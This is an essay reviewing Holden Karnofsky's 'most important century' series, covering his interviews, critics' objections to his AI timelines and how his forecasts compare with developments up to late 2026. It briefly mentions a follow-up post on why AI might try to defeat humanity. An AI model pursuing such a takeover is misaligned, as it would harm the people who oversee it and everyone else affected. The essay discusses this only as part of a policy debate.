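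Karnofsky replied that the hardest jobs to automate might have little to do with intelligence. People may want a human teacher or nurse, and regulators may insist on one. AI was advancing much faster in software than in robotics, so taking the cap off a bottle of water might be harder to automate than writing a hit song. He concluded that AI could take a scientist's job before a teacher's.

This works well for theorists but is less convincing for the growth loop, because Karnofsky had just said that robots would do most of the AI chip manufacturing. If machines cannot do physical tasks as simple as opening a bottle, people will have to build many of the factories and run many of the experiments. He suggested that enough AI minds could find ways around such obstacles, for instance by simulating experiments, but did not explain how they would check that the simulations were right.

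### What success would look like

Patel asked for a concrete picture of things going right, whereas Klein had asked what could go wrong. Karnofsky described a future not too different from the last 200 years. AI systems would behave as intended and serve as tools, no single government or person would control them all, and most people would get richer and, he hoped, wiser. He did not want to plan much beyond that. He compared it to seeing a large, fuzzy shape from a ship in a storm and planning how to train the tiger that might live there, when you should steer away.

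Patel said this sounded like chimpanzees hoping to keep humans as tools, when the best they could expect was a nice zoo. Karnofsky thought people might decide, after a century or so, to give some AI systems rights and perhaps votes. Patel asked how voting would work for beings that can copy themselves. Karnofsky agreed that this was a problem and suggested limiting the number of copies, or the number that could vote. He trusted a society that had avoided the worst disasters to work out the details.

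Patel also asked how likely lock-in was if transformative AI came. "A quarter, a third, a half," Karnofsky said, adding that he was making up the numbers. Bad rulers have always died eventually, and new inventions and ideas have moved power from one country to another. A civilisation that had cured ageing and found everything there was to find would lose these sources of change. Patel wondered whether alignment research might itself lock in today's flawed values. Karnofsky saw alignment mainly as a way to avoid accidents, but he agreed that people might use obedient AI to lock in something terrible. He could imagine deliberately locking in a rule that no single person may ever hold all the power.

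Patel asked what Karnofsky would do if a company were three months from deploying a model that might lead to human-level AI. Karnofsky said that much of his response would be "flailing around and freaking out", because philanthropists are good at building fields over decades and many of the people Open Philanthropy supported were only starting their careers. With three months left, he would try to devise a test of whether the system was dangerous. If it was, he would use the result to call for a broad slowdown in AI research. This was a change of emphasis, since he had told Klein that he doubted he could make much progress on slowing AI down, but the call for a slowdown depended on having a convincing demonstration of the danger first.

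### OpenAI and Anthropic

Patel also brought up Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI as an example of giving that might do harm. Karnofsky said part of the purpose was to get a seat on OpenAI's board at an important early stage. He held the seat from 2017 to 2021, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a copy of his Wikipedia biography. He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place. His overall verdict on the grant makes no sense as printed in the transcript, but he defends the grant in the rest of his answer. Patel moved on to ethics without asking what Karnofsky had achieved on the board.

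Earlier in the same interview, Karnofsky had mentioned that his wife and brother-in-law both worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. He did not name Daniela and Dario Amodei or say that they had since co-founded Anthropic. He had told 80,000 Hours a long story about using his first meeting with Open Philanthropy's main donors as a cover for a date with his future wife, but he did not mention her work. He named her on Klein's show as the author of a forthcoming book. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in Wilson's notes.

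Karnofsky did not hide the marriage. He thanked his wife on the series' summary page, and he has said that he often mentioned the conflict of interest on Cold Takes when he wrote about related subjects. He has also said that she pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, though the pledge is not legally binding. But few podcast listeners would have known any of this. This gap mattered most on Klein's show, where Karnofsky argued that AI was coming and that he did not want the job of stopping it. He may well have believed this, and his wife's job does not make it wrong, but listeners should have known that she was helping to run a company that builds AI. Later interviewers were less likely to miss the subject, because Karnofsky went to work at Anthropic himself. The podcast Clearer Thinking mentioned his job there in its introduction, and 80,000 Hours devoted several parts of a later episode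 to whether anyone can trust the company.

### How far the series travelled

Karnofsky had given Wiblin a practical reason for wanting an audience. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team needed more people who shared its view of the world and would start new projects. It had more money than good projects to spend it on, and he did not think that finding every deserving applicant would even double its grants. A small audience of people choosing careers could be more useful for that purpose than a large one. Wiblin's episode ended with an advertisement for an Open Philanthropy fellowship that would place people in Washington to work on AI and biotechnology policy. Klein's episode had no such advertisement.

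The series was easy to find. Cold Takes offered it as blog posts, a podcast, a printable PDF and a Kindle book for $0.99, the lowest price Karnofsky could set. There was also a free Kindle file and a single long recording, *The "most important century" series (consolidated)*. We can't tell from this how many people read or heard the series, and the pages for the recording and for Wiblin's, Wilson's and Patel's interviews have no download figures.

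80,000 Hours helped to spread the series with an article, *This could be the most important century*. The article recommended alignment research and better government decision-making, among other priorities, and linked to a sceptical essay by MacAskill. It went a little further than Karnofsky by saying there was a good case for a better than 50% chance that a group of technologies, including digital people, would arrive in our lifetimes, whereas his published odds were for transformative AI alone. The article shows that an organisation close to Karnofsky took him seriously, which is unsurprising because Open Philanthropy provided much of its funding.

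There is less evidence of the series' wider reach. Open Philanthropy's selected press list includes four interviews with Karnofsky between the start of 2021 and January 2023. Two are halves of the same 80,000 Hours conversation, and the others are Klein's and Patel's. The list is incomplete, since it omits Wilson's interview, but Klein's is the only one of the four from a general news organisation.

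On 17 October 2021, a blog for a philosophy class reposted the notes to Klein's episode under the title *Effective Altruism, How to Do the Most Good, worldview diversification, future AI…* (2021). Of the two readers who commented, one admitted never having looked at a charity's annual report, and the other thought charity was an inefficient way to fix social problems. Neither mentioned AI, which might be expected since the episode spent its first 45 minutes on charity, though two comments prove very little.

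The clearest signs of influence come from the people who talked to Karnofsky. Klein kept reading the blog, and Karnofsky, in *Cold Links*, answered Klein's tweets about a post outside the series. Karnofsky told Patel that public criticism had prompted much of what he wrote about the argument's weak points, though none of it had made him give up the thesis. Other readers had told him that he was underselling the thesis and that AI would come much sooner. Patel said that trying to think of objections had left him a little more convinced, and that he had begun to wonder whether he could do something useful early in his career. When Karnofsky asked if he had any ideas, Patel said no, but that he would think hard about it in two or three months.

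## What written critics said, and how the claims look in 2026

The most obvious objection to the thesis is that it is improbable. There have been many centuries and may be many more, and at most one can be the most important. Will MacAskill argued along these lines in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, and Karnofsky admitted that a similar thought had been his biggest source of hesitation.

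### Why this century?

In August 2021 Karnofsky put numbers on the objection. He started from his estimate of a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. If it came, he thought there was at least an even chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he thought there was at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying these numbers gives about a 33% chance that humans lose their central role and a 17% chance that their replacements can also build such a civilisation. These figures are close to the 15–30% he gave for this being the most important century "in one sense or another".

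Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all. If we knew nothing else about this century, the chance that it is the most important would be at most one in a thousand. Karnofsky himself thinks civilisation could last for billions of years, or tens of millions of centuries, which lowers the chance to below one in ten million. Raising it to one in five would take evidence about 2.5 million times as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false.

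Karnofsky replied that this century is not a random one, because if civilisation has billions of years ahead of it, we live very near the start, when the events that shape the rest are more likely to happen. He thought it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to start within 100,000 years, which gives each of the next thousand centuries about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being when it starts. He said this still left him about 100 times short of his estimate, though by his own figures the gap is 150 to 300 times. He needed the evidence about AI to close it.

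Karnofsky had already made this reply less formally in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, where he supported it with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a galaxy with so many stars. He could imagine less strange situations, such as living in a crowded galaxy long after its settlement, or in a world where space travel and computers seemed impossible. But space travel looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty. He favoured the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare and that our species has already got past the least likely steps. Signs of intelligent life elsewhere would have changed his mind considerably, because whatever had stopped those species from spreading would probably stop us too.

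An AI safety researcher at DeepMind, who summarised the series in October 2021, set out the reply more carefully. He wrote that someone could reasonably be 70% sure that humanity will never spread through the galaxy, but that being 99% sure would take very confident beliefs about what prevents it. So even a sceptic should allow some chance that we live in the most important 100,000 years. The limit on economic growth narrows this down, because at most about 82 centuries can have growth as fast as ours. The researcher had been uneasy because claims about AI sounded so grand, and he now felt significantly more comfortable with them. But he noted that someone could accept how early we are and conclude that we live in a simulation, or that something will almost certainly wipe us out. In either case, work on AI risk today might have no extraordinary effect.

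None of this establishes when AI will arrive. Karnofsky had a better starting point for that question in an Open Philanthropy report that used as little information about AI as possible. Its method resembles an old puzzle about how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen every day so far. Someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, might know only how long people have been trying to build AI, how much effort they have put in and whether they have succeeded. To that person, thousands of years of failure would suggest that success is far off, but sixty-five years would be much weaker evidence of that, especially if the next few decades will contain a large share of all the research and computation ever devoted to AI.

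The report put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at between 5% and 35%, with a best guess of 20%. Karnofsky's estimate of two-thirds is only about three times that best guess. The comparison was a good answer to people who thought his AI forecast absurd, but it didn't give similar support to the other half of his thesis, about what would follow from such AI.

He also answered people who said that researchers had always promised such AI soon. The history he cited shows one period of very high expectations, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial systems.

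### The charge of vagueness

Spencer Becker-Kahn read drafts of some of the posts when joining a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was astonished that so many clever people accepted an unusual worldview based on fairly informal arguments. In a long 2023 essay, Becker-Kahn argued that the series was too vague for anyone to refute.

Karnofsky never explains how to measure a century's importance, so nobody can compare two centuries or show that this one falls short. His summary says that we "could" be in the most important century, but he gives his 15–30% estimate in another post. One of his two definitions calls the century most important "due to" a transition away from human control of events. Becker-Kahn complained that this definition mixes up what the claim means with the reasons for believing it.

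The essay's best example of a shifting claim is from the "wild" post, where Karnofsky wrote that his view and the view that we will settle the galaxy in 100,000 years are the same "in the scheme of things". Becker-Kahn replied that the whole question was whether this century is the special one. If settling the galaxy is a necessary step in the argument, it should matter which of the next thousand centuries it happens in. If it isn't necessary, it is hard to see why Karnofsky spends so long on it. Karnofsky also wrote that he would still think the series was right in an important way if he was wrong about the "most important century", a phrase he had chosen partly as a wake-up call. Becker-Kahn thought this was a way to avoid criticism, since Karnofsky kept using the phrase.

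Becker-Kahn was also dissatisfied with the reply about priors, because Karnofsky lists ways in which our time is unusual, such as fast economic growth, but does not show that a century with fast growth is more likely to produce transformative AI. Becker-Kahn added that great uncertainty about the date does not favour an early one, since AI could also take longer than expected. The logic is right, but the criticism is a little unfair to Karnofsky, who mostly used growth to argue that he needed less evidence and then offered separate forecasts for AI.

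The last complaint was about style. Karnofsky calls his thesis "wacky" and says he lives in a "different headspace" from people who expect a normal future. Becker-Kahn compared this to opening with "What I'm about to say might sound crazy, but...", which makes listeners reluctant to object that it does sound crazy. This framing may also appeal to idealistic young people who would like to live at the most exciting time in history. Vivid details about digital people and galactic settlement can make the story sound more plausible, although each added claim makes the whole less likely.

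Readers first replied that Becker-Kahn had misrepresented what Karnofsky claimed about rigour. On the series' summary page at Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that his work at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy taught him to take odd ideas seriously and to test them "with as much rigor as possible". That describes a mindset, not how he wrote the posts. Becker-Kahn thought the paraphrase was fair because Karnofsky's next sentence mentions a lot of investment in examining the thesis. But Becker-Kahn agreed that Karnofsky had not claimed to write the posts with as much rigour as possible.

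Another reader said that the posts were meant to be accessible, and would have preferred an attack on the strongest version of the thesis. A third replied that anyone who wants to raise people's probability estimate from one in ten million to one in five should present that version himself.

A better defence is to drop the title's claim that this century is the most important. In a discussion of a different critical essay, one reader pointed out that the number of later revolutions as big as AI could change the odds of a "most important century" tenfold but would barely change what anyone should do now. A viewer of an animated version of the series similarly asked what difference it would make if this were only the 17th most important century. It would make very little, because people can worry about misaligned AI without ranking ten million centuries. Most of the argument about priors then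 becomes unnecessary.

This defence does not work for the claim about lock-in, a permanently settled future. In a second post on the series' weak points, Karnofsky called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report behind it. Yet the idea that events this century could affect life for billions of years depends on lock-in.

### Few critics from outside

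Most of the detailed criticism came from effective altruists or people close to them. Zoe Cremer, a critic of the movement, cited Cold Takes as an example of an "often-incomprehensible fantasy about the future". Her remark was more a dismissal than an argument. Effective altruists who discussed it thought it uncharitable, and one objected that the blog is very clear, whether or not you agree with it.

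Karnofsky emailed his argument to the economist Tyler Cowen, who published the message on Marginal Revolution in March 2022 as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Karnofsky wrote that he did not see how anyone could put the chance of transformative AI this century below about one in three. He said that all his comparisons with the brain pointed to this century, as did surveys of experts and the forecasting site Metaculus. He found specific arguments for a date after 2100 "reasonably close to nonexistent". Even the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that AI of the usual kind might take longer, expected software copies of human brains to cause explosive growth this century.

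Karnofsky compared the situation to early January 2020, when people knew enough about COVID to be highly alert but not enough to be sure, and warned that certainty might come too late. Cowen gave him the last word "for now" and did not rebut him in the post.

The lack of published arguments for a late date is weaker evidence than Karnofsky made it sound. Becker-Kahn's essay borrows a point from the economist Philip Trammell about arguments built on a long chain of plausible steps. People who reject such an argument mostly object to different steps, so believers can answer each of them separately, and many others never engage with it at all. Believers then feel they have dealt with every objection. But many people remained unconvinced or did not think the argument worth their time, and that is some evidence against it.

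### AI that does research

In 2021 Karnofsky told listeners that AI was not yet advancing science on its own. By November 2026 it was, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers already had a randomised algorithm that fast and a non-random one that was very nearly as fast, but Scott Aaronson explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that closing the gap had been a huge open problem for decades. His wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on it.

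Khanna and his colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. They checked, simplified and clarified the work. Generating ideas is one of the activities Karnofsky wanted PASTA to perform, and in 2021 many people would have considered it one of the hardest.

AI is still some way from PASTA, which would have to do essentially all the human work in research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their results were very uneven. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI said that humans were still central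 to AI development.

A jump from 23% to 46% in seven months is very fast, but by Karnofsky's account the last few per cent may matter most. In his October 2021 post on bottlenecks, he wrote that everything would slow down if people still had to do more than a small, limited set of research tasks. The spanning tree result doesn't test whether AI can take over the rest, because proving that an algorithm works doesn't require a laboratory.

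Similarly, he said the AI researchers who were surveyed might have been imagining machines slightly less capable than the question literally described, or machines that people did not trust with important tasks. Such AI could arrive on the predicted date and still have much less impact than he expected.

### The dates

Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts, with even odds of transformative AI by 2060, now look late. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human AI researchers. The group's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first milestone is narrower than PASTA, since it covers only AI research. The second is closer to PASTA, but the group describes it as AI that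 could automate all white-collar work, and a lot of science also involves physical work.

If they are right, Karnofsky's middle date was more than 30 years too late, and if they are a decade too early, it was still more than 20 years too late. His estimate of "more than 10%" by 2036 would not be refuted, because it allowed for an early arrival, but the readers who told him he was underselling the thesis would have been closer to the truth.

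There are good reasons to be cautious about the new forecasts. Their biggest source was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development much. One of their simpler projections, based on how much staff say AI helps them, gives mid-2028 instead.

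METR's own tests of public models also show rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure, which makes precise forecasts harder.

### Growth and slowing down

Karnofsky predicted faster AI progress, but he also expected AI to restart the growth loop and speed up the whole economy. One company improving its models twice as fast is very different from explosive growth, which Open Philanthropy defined as more than 30% a year for the world economy. Growth has been nowhere near that rate.

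In 2021 Karnofsky had considered the objection that if AI were about to change everything, it should at least be speeding up the American economy already. He thought this reasonable and said it made him especially sceptical that the change would come by 2036. The events of 2026 suggest he gave the lack of faster growth too much weight as evidence about AI itself, which has improved enormously without an explosion in growth. It may still be good evidence about AI's effect on the economy. Growth might follow after a delay, or bottlenecks might hold it back for a long time. The historical curve he cited puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, so it is too early to say the curve was wrong.

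His claims about the long-run future are even harder to test. Nobody has created digital people or shown that a society could lock in its values for billions of years. An AI that finds new algorithms makes it more plausible that the technology could arrive this century, but provides little evidence about whether any society could remain stable for that long.

Klein asked whether people should "maybe just not", and Karnofsky answered that AI was coming anyway and that he did not want the job of stopping it. Opinion inside the AI companies has since moved. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. These are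 proposals, and at the same time as Pachocki's warning, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its own research. Still, the chief scientist of a leading AI company could now call publicly for a slowdown, which makes Karnofsky's brief answer to Klein look too pessimistic about what was worth trying.

### Karnofsky after the series

Karnofsky left open in 2021 the question of what people should do. He spent much of the winter of 2022–23 on it, writing a follow-up series on Cold Takes about the implications of the most important century. The series began with why AI might try to defeat humanity and why safety is hard to measure, and ended with posts on jobs, AI companies and governments. It gave readers more guidance than "learn about AI", including a 36-minute post on jobs.

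He later joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff. According to Clearer Thinking, his work there focuses on preparing for highly advanced AI, including designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more dangerous. The policy is close to the rule for very large models that he suggested to 80,000 Hours in 2021, except that Anthropic writes the policy itself and can change it. Anthropic is also the company whose progress METR estimated had doubled in speed.

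Karnofsky was still discussing the thesis in August 2025, when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. The interview covered questions that go back to the growth loop of 2021, including whether researchers have already made the easy discoveries, why each researcher produces less as a field matures, and whether large numbers of AI systems could speed up research.

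His message about what people can do had changed more. In 2021 he gave Klein's and Wiblin's listeners little to act on. When he returned to 80,000 Hours after joining Anthropic, the episode's title referred to dozens of opportunities to make AI safer.
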